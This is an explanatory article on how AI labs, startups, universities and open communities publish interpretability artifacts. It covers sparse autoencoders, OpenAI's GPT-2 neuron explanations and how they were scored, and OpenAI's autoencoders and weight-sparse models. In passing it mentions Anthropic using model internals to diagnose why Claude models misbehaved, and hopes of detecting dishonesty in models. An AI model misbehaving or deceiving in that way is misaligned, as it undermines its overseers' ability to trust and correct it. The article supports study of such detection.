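# How interpretability artifacts are published by AI laboratories, startups, universities and open research communities

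## Interpretability artifacts and the ways they are published

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. An interpretability artifact is a dataset, trained model, program or service that serves this study and that people other than its makers can use. Some artifacts are small, such as a table with one line of text about each unit of a small language model. Others are large engineering projects, such as collections of hundreds of trained networks or servers on which outside users can change a model's computation while it runs. AI laboratories, startups, universities and open research communities all publish artifacts, but they have different ideas of what outside researchers need most.

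### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network of its own, then works on each token separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back on, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of the field, write in this way, leaving out a rescaling step:

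x_mid = x + Attention(x)

x_next = x_mid + MLP(x_mid)

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Everything enters it by addition, so the final vector is a sum, and one can ask how much each part of the network contributed. An activation is any intermediate number or vector that the network computes for a given input.

A neuron is one hidden unit inside the MLP. It measures how well the incoming vector matches a fixed set of weights, then applies a simple nonlinear function to get a single number, its activation. (Many recent models multiply two such measurements together.) The neuron then multiplies a fixed vector by its activation and adds the result to the residual stream (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Its contribution therefore always lies along the same line, and only the strength and sign vary with the text.

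Researchers have often had trouble studying such a network by recording what each neuron responds to, because some neurons respond to unrelated things. The most famous example, retold in Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more concepts to represent than neurons stores the concepts as overlapping directions among its activations. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed in small artificial networks how this can happen when the concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them occur at the same time.

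### Sparse autoencoders, with a small example

Suppose a model's activation has only two numbers, and the model has to represent French text, computer code and legal text. It could use the direction (1, 0) for French, (0, 1) for code and (0.6, 0.8) for legal text. The first number would then rise for French and, to a lesser extent, for legal text, which would be confusing to someone looking at that number alone. Knowing the three directions would explain why it rises for both. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to find such directions from many recorded activations, without being told which concepts to look for.

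It does so by rewriting each activation x as a much longer list of numbers z, most of them zero, and then rebuilding x from z:

z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(z)

The function σ sets negative or small values to zero. The columns of W_dec are the dictionary, one direction per entry, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation. Training lowers the loss by rebuilding x accurately while keeping the penalty S(z) small, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. In early work, S(z) was the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) count the non-zero entries instead, while OpenAI's TopK method drops the penalty and keeps a fixed number of the largest entries. The autoencoder's L0 is the average number of non-zero entries per token. According to Zhang and colleagues, the dictionary typically has 16 to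 128 times as many entries as the activation has numbers.

Lieberum and colleagues call the dictionary entries "latents" to distinguish them from the concepts that the language model itself may be using. The distinction is useful because many latents do not seem to stand for a recognisable concept. Those that do are called "features".

An autoencoder that has learned the three directions above receives the activation x = (3.1, 3.9). With the biases b set to zero, the encoder's scores are 3.1 for French, 3.9 for code and 4.98 for legal text. If σ discards any score below 4, then z = (0, 0, 4.98). The rebuilt activation is 4.98 × (0.6, 0.8), or about (2.99, 3.98), and the squared error is about 0.02. The alternative z = (3.1, 3.9, 0) rebuilds x perfectly but uses two latents instead of one. If each active latent adds λ = 0.1 to the loss, the legal reading has a loss of 0.12 and the French-plus-code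 reading a loss of 0.20, so training favours the legal reading. With λ = 0.01, the losses are 0.03 and 0.02, so training favours French plus code. The favoured reading of the same activation therefore depends on the choice of λ. The formula doesn't show which reading matches what the language model is doing, which is a reason to test a published feature before building on it.

Like a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder has a sparse middle layer, but it learns to predict an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It therefore approximates a step of the model's computation, while an autoencoder represents the model's state at one point.

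### Are the dictionaries necessary?

For some years, most of the field believed that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), an influential early paper on autoencoders from the AI company Anthropic, took this view. It is now in dispute again. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as autoencoders do. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability startup Goodfire, estimates that about 90% of neurons in the model Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting strongly positive and strongly negative activations separately. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also from Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks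 of a related model, and its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. They grant that some neurons are polysemantic.

Part of the disagreement comes from whether a neuron is judged by the inputs that activate it or by what it adds to the output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active when a prompt concerns either John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, or who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron looks very hard to interpret from these prompts, but its output makes sense because it adds "John" in both cases. In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

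In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) treated the 2.9% figure as a limit and measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within it. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but more of them in total, from about 14,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to about 286,000 in the largest. Both sides could be right, because a single neuron may be easy to describe even if a single prediction involves more neurons than anybody could read through.

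Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model and get its neurons without further training. If neurons are good enough to use instead of dictionaries, outsiders can make and publish their own descriptions of them rather than continue to depend on whoever can pay to train dictionaries.

### Kinds of artifact

The simplest kind is an explanation dataset, which pairs each neuron or latent with an automated explanation, a short description by a language model of what the unit responds to. The explanation depends heavily on what information the model is given. *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a latent that an older method labelled "citation numbers". A newer method also gives the explaining model the next token, which was always the number 8 for this latent, so the new label is "say 8". The automated description of the John neuron's triggers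 has the same problem as the older label, because it does not mention John.

Trained dictionaries are the weights of autoencoders and transcoders, and they take a lot of computation and storage to produce. Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's suite for its open-weight Gemma 2 models, has more than 400 autoencoders in its main release. Training them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, and Lieberum and colleagues stored about 20 pebibytes (some 20 million gigabytes) of activations on disk. Few university groups could repeat that, but they can use the weights once they are public. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), for instance, draws on the successor suite, Gemma Scope 2.

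A feature viewer is a website for browsing features that others have found. The largest is probably Neuronpedia, an open-source platform that Johnny Lin created. It shows which texts activate each latent most, which output tokens the latent makes more likely, and how often the latent is active. Visitors can search more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

Libraries are the code for loading a model, recording its activations and making interventions. An intervention changes an activation during a run to see what happens to the output. Steering is an intervention meant to push the model's behaviour in a chosen direction. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) argues that a new interpretability tool can now often be made with a few dollars and a good prompt, and that the difficulty is now in finding and organising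 what people make.

With hosted access, researchers send requests over the internet to a model running on someone else's machines. Other models are made mainly to be studied. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, comes with checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved at many points in training. OpenAI has trained transformers in which most weights are zero, hoping to make their workings easier to follow.

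### A viewer, a weights file and an API

How much outsiders can do with a finding depends heavily on the form in which it is published. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), for example, used two forms. OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4, and others on GPT-2 small, a much older model that anyone can download. One of the GPT-4 latents seems to respond to phrases about things, especially people, being flawed.

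For GPT-4, OpenAI released only a viewer. A researcher can read the passages that activate this latent and decide that the label is wrong, but she cannot test the latent on her own text or switch it off to see whether GPT-4 writes differently. For GPT-2 small, OpenAI released the autoencoders themselves, with code, so she can test a label by experiment. She can run new text through the model, compute z, subtract the latent's direction from the activation and let the model continue. She can also train another autoencoder on the same activations and check whether the latent reappears. Publishing the GPT-4 autoencoder would not have helped her much, because nobody outside OpenAI could get the activations to put through it. Lieberum and colleagues make the same complaint about earlier autoencoders for proprietary models.

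An API, a service that programs can call, falls somewhere in between. Neuronpedia hosts an OpenAI autoencoder for GPT-2 small among many others, and its API lets people process their own text and steer models without needing hardware to run them. But the operator chooses the models and the permitted operations. Lin reported that in June 2025 the site could generate attribution graphs (maps of which latents influenced which others in producing an output) for only one model, Gemma-2-2B. It also limited the number of calls, but raised the limit for free for researchers who asked.

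### Four release channels

A release channel is the type of organization or community that publishes an artifact, together with the terms and maintenance it offers. The first channel is direct release by an AI laboratory such as OpenAI. The rationale is that a model's maker is best placed to explain it because the maker has the weights, training data and computing power, and for a closed model nobody else has any of these. The strongest evidence for this is the work laboratories now do on their own models' failures. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes how Anthropic's team used the internals of its Claude models to find out why they misbehaved, which no outsider could have done.

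Goodfire is an example of a startup that publishes interpretability artifacts. The idea is that selling a product funds better tools, because companies that need to debug or control their models will pay for software that a grant could not sustain. Some of the research behind that software is also published. For example, the study by Tigges and colleagues came with an atlas of neurons that anyone can browse.

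The main university example is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared computing service run from Northeastern University, and its software library, nnsight. NDIF is based on the premise that researchers need access to models more than they need finished artifacts, because a ready-made dictionary suits the questions its makers had in mind and may not suit new ones. Researchers use nnsight to write their own interventions. The library converts each intervention into a graph of operations, which NDIF's machines run on models too large for the researchers' own computers.

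EleutherAI, which began as an online volunteer group, holds that science needs everything to be open, including the training data. Researchers can study what a latent responds to using only the final weights. To find out when it appeared in training and which texts produced it, they also need the checkpoints and the data.

These publication channels overlap. Neuronpedia lists artifacts from OpenAI, Goodfire and EleutherAI on one page, and in January 2026 it announced collaborations with Anthropic, Google DeepMind and NDIF. In a joint release, organisations also share the work of making the artifact. For Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), members of the company's fellowship programme wrote the library that generates attribution graphs, and Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia, built the integration that lets people explore the graphs there. OpenAI, Goodfire,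 NDIF and EleutherAI can each publish without such a partner, in which case each decides alone how long to keep its artifacts working.

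## OpenAI's published explanations of every GPT-2 neuron

On 9 May 2023 OpenAI published a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of its 2019 language model GPT-2. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the explanations. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., 2023) describes the method. The initial idea came from Nick Cammarata, who has since moved to Goodfire.

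Researchers have mostly stopped using this method. They now explain the latents of autoencoders more often than neurons, although the 2026 work on neurons has revived interest in them. Cheaper ways of scoring explanations, such as those in EleutherAI's Delphi software, have largely replaced OpenAI's. OpenAI's prompts have stayed in use longer. Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair* page lists explanations that newer models such as GPT-4o wrote using a modified version of the prompts, including some for latents in Google's Gemma 2B.

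### Explaining, simulating and scoring

OpenAI first ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens each through GPT-2 XL and recorded every neuron's activation on every token. As Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, GPT-4 then received the five excerpts with a neuron's highest activations. Beside each token was the neuron's activation, rescaled to a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 was the neuron's highest recorded activation and negative values became 0. The prompt also included, as examples, a few other neurons with explanations written by OpenAI's researchers. *大语言模型的解释*, a set of Chinese notes on the paper, reproduces a sample in which a neuron has an activation of 3 on "together", 7 on "ness" and 1 on "town", and the explanation is "phrases related to community".

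To test an explanation, OpenAI gave it to a second copy of GPT-4, the simulator, along with other excerpts with the activations removed. The simulator predicted the activation on each token, again from 0 to 10. OpenAI averaged the possible numbers, weighted by the probabilities the simulator assigned to them, rather than using its single best guess. In an example from *explanations.py*, the file in OpenAI's code that defines the score, the simulator gives a 10% chance to 0, 70% to 1 and 20% to 2, so the simulated activation is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Predicting one token at a time was slow, so OpenAI found a way to prompt the simulator for a whole excerpt at once.

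The score is the correlation between the simulated activations s and the real activations r over all the tokens in all the excerpts:

score = Σ(s − s̄)(r − r̄) / √( Σ(s − s̄)² · Σ(r − r̄)² )

Here s̄ and r̄ are the averages. A perfect simulation scores 1, and an explanation unrelated to the neuron scores about 0. Doubling every simulated activation doesn't change the score, because correlation measures only whether the two sets of activations rise and fall together.

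The table illustrates this with six tokens from the "community" sample. The real activations are from that sample, and the simulated ones are invented. One simulator uses the explanation "phrases related to community" and gives the same value to each word that fits. The other uses the explanation "the ending -ness".

| Token | Real | Simulated from "community" | Simulated from "-ness" |
|---|---|---|---|
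| together | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| ness | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| in | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| our | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| town | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| is | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the "community" explanation, the numerator is 22 and the two sums under the square root are 24 and 38.8, so the score is 22 / 30.5, or 0.72. The "-ness" explanation scores 0.91. It misses two of the three tokens on which the neuron was active, but it predicts the largest activation correctly, and large activations affect a correlation most. More text might well reverse the ranking, since a neuron for "-ness" would also have to be active on "darkness".

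Neuronpedia built its first scorer on OpenAI's code and found a GPT-2 small neuron whose best-scoring explanation was "female pronouns and related phrases". However, the neuron was active on the token "she" only where "she" was the first part of "shelled".

OpenAI also had a more direct test, the ablation score. It replaces the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model runs and measures how much the model's predictions change. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) give the formula in *Automated Interpretability*, their notes for a university class. In simplified notation it is:

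ablation score = 1 − D(simulated) / D(mean)

D(simulated) is the average change in the model's predictions when simulated activations replace the real ones, and D(mean) is the change when the neuron is held at its average activation. A score of 1 means the model behaves as before, and 0 means the simulation did no better than the constant average. OpenAI mostly relied on correlation because ablation takes much more computation, and on average the two scores rise together. But according to the Chinese notes, explanations with a correlation of 0.9 had an average ablation score of only 0.3 on random text, and 0.6 when half the excerpts strongly activated the neuron. So an explanation could predict a neuron's activations very well and still miss much of the neuron's effect on the model's predictions.

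### Most of the explanations scored badly

The average score was about 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in the later layers. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, but said most of these neurons were not very interesting. A later count of the published data found about 1,700, only 0.6% of the total. Jeff Wu, who co-led the project, said in remarks quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors* that many neurons respond to five or six different things with no discernible pattern, and that sometimes there is a pattern but GPT-4 cannot find it.

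OpenAI also paid contractors to write explanations, which scored higher than GPT-4's but still low. This suggests that a better explainer would have raised the scores only somewhat, and that many neurons' activations cannot be predicted from any short description. The simulator could also have lowered the scores, since it was less accurate than humans.

OpenAI raised the scores by asking GPT-4 to think of counterexamples and revise its explanation, and by changing the activation function of the model under study. The largest gain came from explaining directions in a layer's activations instead of single neurons. OpenAI started from a random direction, had GPT-4 explain it, adjusted the direction to fit the simulated activations better, and repeated the process. In layer 10 the resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, against 0.147 for the layer's neurons. The comparison favors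 the directions because OpenAI had tuned them to score well, and a direction that is easy to describe may not be one the model uses. Still, the result was an early sign that looking for directions might work better, which is also the idea behind sparse autoencoders.

### What OpenAI released, and what it left users to buy

For each neuron, the dataset includes the text excerpts that activated it most, samples of weaker and random activations, the scored explanations and the simulations used to score them. It also lists the neurons and tokens to which each neuron is most strongly connected. A researcher who doubts an explanation can use this data to develop another. OpenAI also published the code for explaining and scoring, which SourceForge's *Automated Interpretability* (2025) lists under the permissive MIT licence, and a website, Neuron Viewer, for browsing the results. It later added data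 for GPT-2 small, the smallest model in the family.

GPT-2's parameters were already public, but the models that wrote and scored the explanations were closed. Anyone who wanted to re-explain a neuron or score their own explanation had to pay for calls to OpenAI's API. Neuronpedia put the cost of scoring one explanation on 20 short texts at about 30 cents. At that rate, scoring one explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL would cost about $92,000.

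Simulation requires the probabilities of the possible answers, which OpenAI's API did not provide for GPT-4. Lee and colleagues therefore had to use a weaker model, GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct, as their simulator. Outsiders could read the official scores and recompute the correlations from the stored simulations, but they could not run the original scoring procedure on a new explanation.

SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability by openai*, a summary of the repository's notes, reports that OpenAI found a bug in its implementation of GELU, the nonlinear function that GPT-2's neurons apply. The published activations therefore differ slightly from those of the original model. This is unlikely to change the explanations, but researchers who run GPT-2 themselves may not get exactly the same activations. According to the notes, the results for GPT-2 small also should not be compared directly with those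 for GPT-2 XL, because OpenAI used a different method for the smaller model.

### Why publish explanations that mostly fail?

OpenAI argued that the traditional way of working out what neurons do, by inspecting them one at a time, does not scale to networks with tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. An automated method could cover a whole model, and it should improve as the models that write the explanations improve. OpenAI presented the work as part of a plan to automate alignment research. It hoped eventually to interpret its largest models well enough to detect safety problems before and after deployment, but acknowledged that the method was far from revealing something like dishonesty.

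On this view, low scores were a reason to publish. OpenAI called its explanations "imperfect" and hoped that other researchers would improve on them, and the scores gave those researchers a baseline. Including the scores was probably the best thing about the release, because a dataset of plausible labels without them would have looked more impressive and been much harder to criticise.

Early evidence was mixed on whether scores would rise as AI improved. According to Atkinson and Feucht, scores rose slowly with better explainers but fell sharply with larger subject models (the models being explained). If both trends had continued, explainers would have had to improve quickly just to keep scores from falling.

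Outsiders improved on the method. Lee and colleagues, whose joint first author was at a high school, thought the original prompt was hard to follow because it put a number after every token. They replaced it with the plain text followed by a list of the most active tokens, which cut the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125, which is still very low but about the same as GPT-4 got with the original prompt (0.121). Five of the team also rated explanations without knowing which prompt had produced them, and the average rating for GPT-3.5's rose from 3.5 to 4.3 out of 5. With GPT-4 as the explainer, the choice of prompt made no significant difference.

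### Testing the most confident explanations

A low average score would matter less if users could trust the highest-scoring explanations. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* by checking whether a neuron is active on the text its explanation describes and whether the model uses the neuron as the explanation suggests.

For the first test, which they call the observational mode, they treat an explanation E as a set of strings. "Years between 2000 and 2003" would include "2000", "2001" and so on. The explanation is correct if, for every test string q:

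activation on q > 0 if and only if q belongs to E

An explanation can fail because the neuron is inactive on text that fits the description, or because it is active on text that doesn't.

Huang and colleagues drew 300 explanations at random from the roughly 1,700 that scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether that text fit the explanation. They checked the test sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the invalid ones.

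The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that their explanations described (the precision), and 50% of the strings that activated them fitted the explanations (the recall). The average F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 0.56, compared with zero for explanations paired with random neurons. The explanations were still often wrong. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

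These explanations could have scored above 0.8 even if they were too broad, because OpenAI computed each score on ten excerpts, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but has the explanation "2000 and 2001". Half of the explanation is wrong, but the score drops only if "2001" appears in one of the random excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, there is about a 0.5% chance of this happening. EleutherAI later also criticized random text as a weak test of whether an explanation is too broad.

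The observational test is strict in that it counts any activation above zero, while GPT-4 had seen only each neuron's strongest examples. OpenAI claimed only that a score of 0.8 meant an explanation covered most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". Some of the low recall probably comes from weak activations that nobody had tried to explain. Weak activations don't explain the low precision, though, because a neuron for days of the week should respond to Thursday.

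The second test, the intervention mode, asks what happens to the model's output when the neuron changes. Suppose an explanation says that a neuron represents years. GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2000 is", and the experimenter records the neuron's activation. The model then processes "The year after 2023 is", but with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. In general, for a base prompt b and a source prompt s:

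output on b, with the neuron set to its value on s = output on s

Huang and colleagues mostly did this with groups of neurons, since models often spread a concept over many of them. They chose common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations, which covered about 80,000 explanations. They then gave the model tasks such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by explanation score, changed the top 1%, 6%, 12% and so on, and counted how often the output changed as predicted. For comparison, they also changed random neurons and the neurons whose activations best matched the concept in the test inputs.

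Huang and colleagues found that, on most tasks, choosing neurons by their explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. It worked better for numbers, but still much worse than matching neurons to concepts directly. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best matched a concept accounted for 80% of the effect, so choosing by explanation missed neurons that mattered. They found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

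This result is strong evidence against using the dataset as a whole to decide which neurons to edit, but it is weaker evidence than the first result about the few hundred most confident explanations. An average layer has only about 35 neurons with explanations that score 0.8 or more, and 6% of a layer is 384 neurons, so most of the groups must have included many explanations that OpenAI had already scored as poor.

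The explanations are also vague, which better scores would not fix. More than 30% contain the phrase "related to". An explanation such as "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" leaves unclear whether the neuron should respond to a question mark. Huang and colleagues suggest that explanations might be better written in a programming language, though they would then lose their main attraction, which is that anyone can read them.

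OpenAI had conceded much of this in advance. In its announcement, it said that some neurons may be too complex for a short description or may represent concepts for which people have no words, and that the method explains what activates a neuron, not what the neuron does. A neuron that is active on full stops might help predict a capital letter or count sentences, and the explanation would be the same. OpenAI also warned that even high-scoring explanations could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because they describe only a correlation. Huang and colleagues found something close to this, and they thank two of the OpenAI authors, William Saunders and Henk Tillman, for discussing the evaluation with them. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis. OpenAI saw the work as a first attempt that others could improve, while Huang and colleagues thought the explanations useful for suggesting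 hypotheses but risky to build on.

### Later uses of the dataset

Most later work with the dataset has studied the method or reused the raw activations, without relying on the explanations being true. Lee and colleagues used the published explanations as a reference for comparing prompts, but mostly kept to neurons with high scores because they did not consider the rest reliable. *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* used each neuron's recorded activations to study how similarly the tokens in that neuron's category activate it. In October 2026, *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* included 400 of the GPT-2 XL neurons in a study of shortcuts in the data that researchers use to evaluate explanations.

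## Sparse autoencoders and other tools released directly by AI laboratories

In June 2024, a year after the neuron explanations, OpenAI made its next large interpretability release, sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 small and GPT-4. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) describes the method, parts of which other laboratories have since used.

### Choosing the number of active latents

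Early autoencoders used the penalty λ · S(z), so a researcher who wanted about 32 active latents per token had to train with several values of λ and see which came closest. The penalty also pushed down the activations of the right latents, so the trained autoencoders tended to underestimate activations. Gao and colleagues confirmed this by fixing which latents were active and then adjusting their activations to rebuild the input as well as possible. In autoencoders trained with the penalty, this raised the activations on average.

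OpenAI removed the penalty, leaving only the squared reconstruction error, and used an activation function called TopK, an idea from 2013:

z = TopK(W_enc (x − b_pre))

Here b_pre is a learned offset that starts near the middle of the activations and is added back by the decoder. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero, so with k = 32 every token has exactly 32 active latents (L0 = 32). In the earlier example with French, code and legal text, k = 1 would keep the legal score of 4.98 and discard the other two. TopK removes the need to choose λ, but someone still has to choose k. A full stop probably needs fewer latents than a line of algebra, and Gao and colleagues grant that using exactly k latents on every token is probably not ideal.

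A TopK autoencoder also tends to do badly if a user later runs it with a larger k than it had in training. A variant called MultiTopK adds a second reconstruction error to the loss:

loss = L(k) + L(4k) / 8

L(k) is the squared error with k active latents. The user can then change the number of active latents after training and still get a sensible reconstruction, though results at the original k are slightly worse.

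### Dead latents

A latent that is never among the top k gets no training signal, so it never improves. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had been inactive for 10 million tokens. In their tests, up to 90% of latents died when no preventive measures were used. In an earlier autoencoder from Anthropic, only 12 million of the 34 million latents were alive.

OpenAI had two remedies. At the start of training, it pointed each latent's encoder direction the same way as its dictionary direction, so that the latent responded to the same direction it wrote. It also added an auxiliary loss, AuxK:

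e = x − x̂

ê = W_dec z_dead

full loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + (1/32) · ‖e − ê‖²

The vector z_dead contains only the highest-scoring dead latents, typically 512. The extra term trains them to predict e, the part of the activation that the live latents did not reconstruct. A dead latent that predicts e well can become active again. AuxK adds about 10% to training compute. With both remedies, only 7% of the latents in the 16-million-latent GPT-4 autoencoder were dead.

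### What a bigger dictionary buys

Gao and colleagues measured reconstruction error on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than always guessing the average activation. For GPT-4, the error fell with the computation spent on training the autoencoder:

L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056 · C^(−0.084)

C is expressed as a fraction of the computation OpenAI used to train GPT-4. One ten-millionth of GPT-4's training computation gives an error of about 0.31, and a hundred times more gives about 0.24. An error of 0.09 would remain however much computation OpenAI used, perhaps because some of the activation is noise or has a structure that a sparse dictionary cannot represent.

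This law says little about whether the latents are any good, since a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach. Gao and colleagues therefore also trained autoencoders until they stopped improving and fitted the error to the number of latents, n, and the number active, k:

L(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

The formula's second term is the floor, which is about 0.20 with k = 32 and about 0.18 with k = 128. Doubling the dictionary reduces the first term by about 11% with k = 32 and about 14% with k = 128. The formula works only while k is far below the number of entries in the activation.

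Larger dictionaries also need more text. OpenAI trained the 16-million-latent autoencoder on 40 billion tokens and could not afford to train it until it stopped improving. Larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. OpenAI thought that a full map of a frontier model might need billions or trillions of features. If so, very few organisations could ever pay for such a map.

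### Four tests of quality

An autoencoder with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but nobody would learn anything from it. Gao and colleagues therefore used four tests besides reconstruction error.

The first test replaced GPT-4's activations with the rebuilt ones and measured how well the model still predicted text. On a common scale, where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving the model unchanged, the largest autoencoder scored 98.2%. Zeroing the activations wrecks the model, so almost any replacement scores well on this scale. Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-4 does with the autoencoder inserted, and found that it was 10% of the computation used to train GPT-4. OpenAI included this less flattering figure in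 its announcement.

Another test measured how well the best single latent did on each of 61 classification tasks, such as detecting sentiment. It takes little compute, but it relies on researchers already knowing which features a model should have.

The third test was whether simple explanations fit the latents. OpenAI's earlier method scored broad explanations too highly. For example, one latent was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the method gave a high score to an explanation that covered every "stop". Gao and colleagues instead automatically described each latent with short patterns of tokens and wildcards, and checked the patterns for precision and recall. They also ran GPT-2 small with activations simulated from the patterns. At best, GPT-2 small then predicted text better than a model that looks only at the previous token, but the patterns left most of what the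 autoencoder captured unexplained.

The last test measured how widely the effect spread over the possible output tokens when one latent was switched off at a time. For GPT-2 small, the spread was 10–14% of the maximum, compared with 60% for a single entry of the residual stream, so the latents had much more specific effects.

Larger dictionaries generally did better on all four measures. But when Gao and colleagues looked at random examples of text that activated a latent, a large fraction did not fit a single concept, especially in GPT-4. They also suspected that their 64-token excerpts were too short to show GPT-4's most interesting behaviour.

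### Weights for GPT-2, a website for GPT-4

OpenAI released working autoencoders only for GPT-2 small, then five years old. It released just a viewer for GPT-4, which was close to its best model at the time (GPT-4o had come out the month before).

The programmer Simon Willison tried the viewer on the day of the release and found feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval with telling your doctor about your prescriptions. The viewer doesn't show text on which a latent stayed inactive, so readers can't tell how many passages about human flaws were missed by the GPT-4 latent that seems to represent them. They also can't check the 10% and 7% figures.

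Gao and colleagues found a latent for profanity in a GPT-2 small autoencoder with 131,072 latents. When they forced its activation to negative values, GPT-2 produced much less profanity. The released suite includes autoencoders of that size, so anyone can try the same experiment.

OpenAI's announcement gives no reason for withholding the GPT-4 autoencoder. One plausible reason is that releasing it would have revealed the width of GPT-4's residual stream, since each dictionary entry is as long as the activation it helps to rebuild. OpenAI has kept GPT-4's architecture secret, and the paper reports computation only as a fraction of GPT-4's. Safety could also have been a reason, because a dictionary of features might help people manipulate a model, though only if they had access to its activations.

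### OpenAI's debugger and its sparse models

Earlier in 2024, OpenAI released the Transformer Debugger, a program for investigating why a small model such as GPT-2 small predicts one next token rather than another. The user enters a prompt and two candidate tokens, and the program ranks neurons, attention heads and latents by how much they contributed to the prediction of one token over the other. The user can then switch some of them off and see whether the prediction changes. Gao and colleagues used a similar ranking to find the profanity latent.

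In November 2025 OpenAI published *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained models that should be easier to explain, instead of trying to explain an ordinary model after training. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero. In the sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained nonzero, so each neuron had few connections to trace.

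They trained the models on Python code and wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same type of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping it able to do the task. The remaining part, called the circuit, was about 16 times smaller than the circuit in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One neuron detects any quotation mark and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head then finds the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

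The researchers could also use a circuit to predict a model's mistakes. One model counted nested brackets by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, so they expected a long list to dilute the average and cause errors. It did, and long lists also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence of understanding than a plausible label, though tracing each circuit by hand took a researcher about a day.

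OpenAI released the weights of all the sparse models in the experiments, along with the circuits and the code to display them. Outside researchers have used the models for work that requires access to every weight. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) tested whether weights can be explained individually. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be, far more than in ordinary models.

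OpenAI's weight-sparse models are far less capable than its best models and probably always will be. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues describe them as extremely inefficient to train and run, and had trouble keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) mentions extracting sparse circuits from existing models as one way around this inefficiency, but the experiments on this are preliminary.

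### Suites for open-weight models from Google DeepMind and Alibaba

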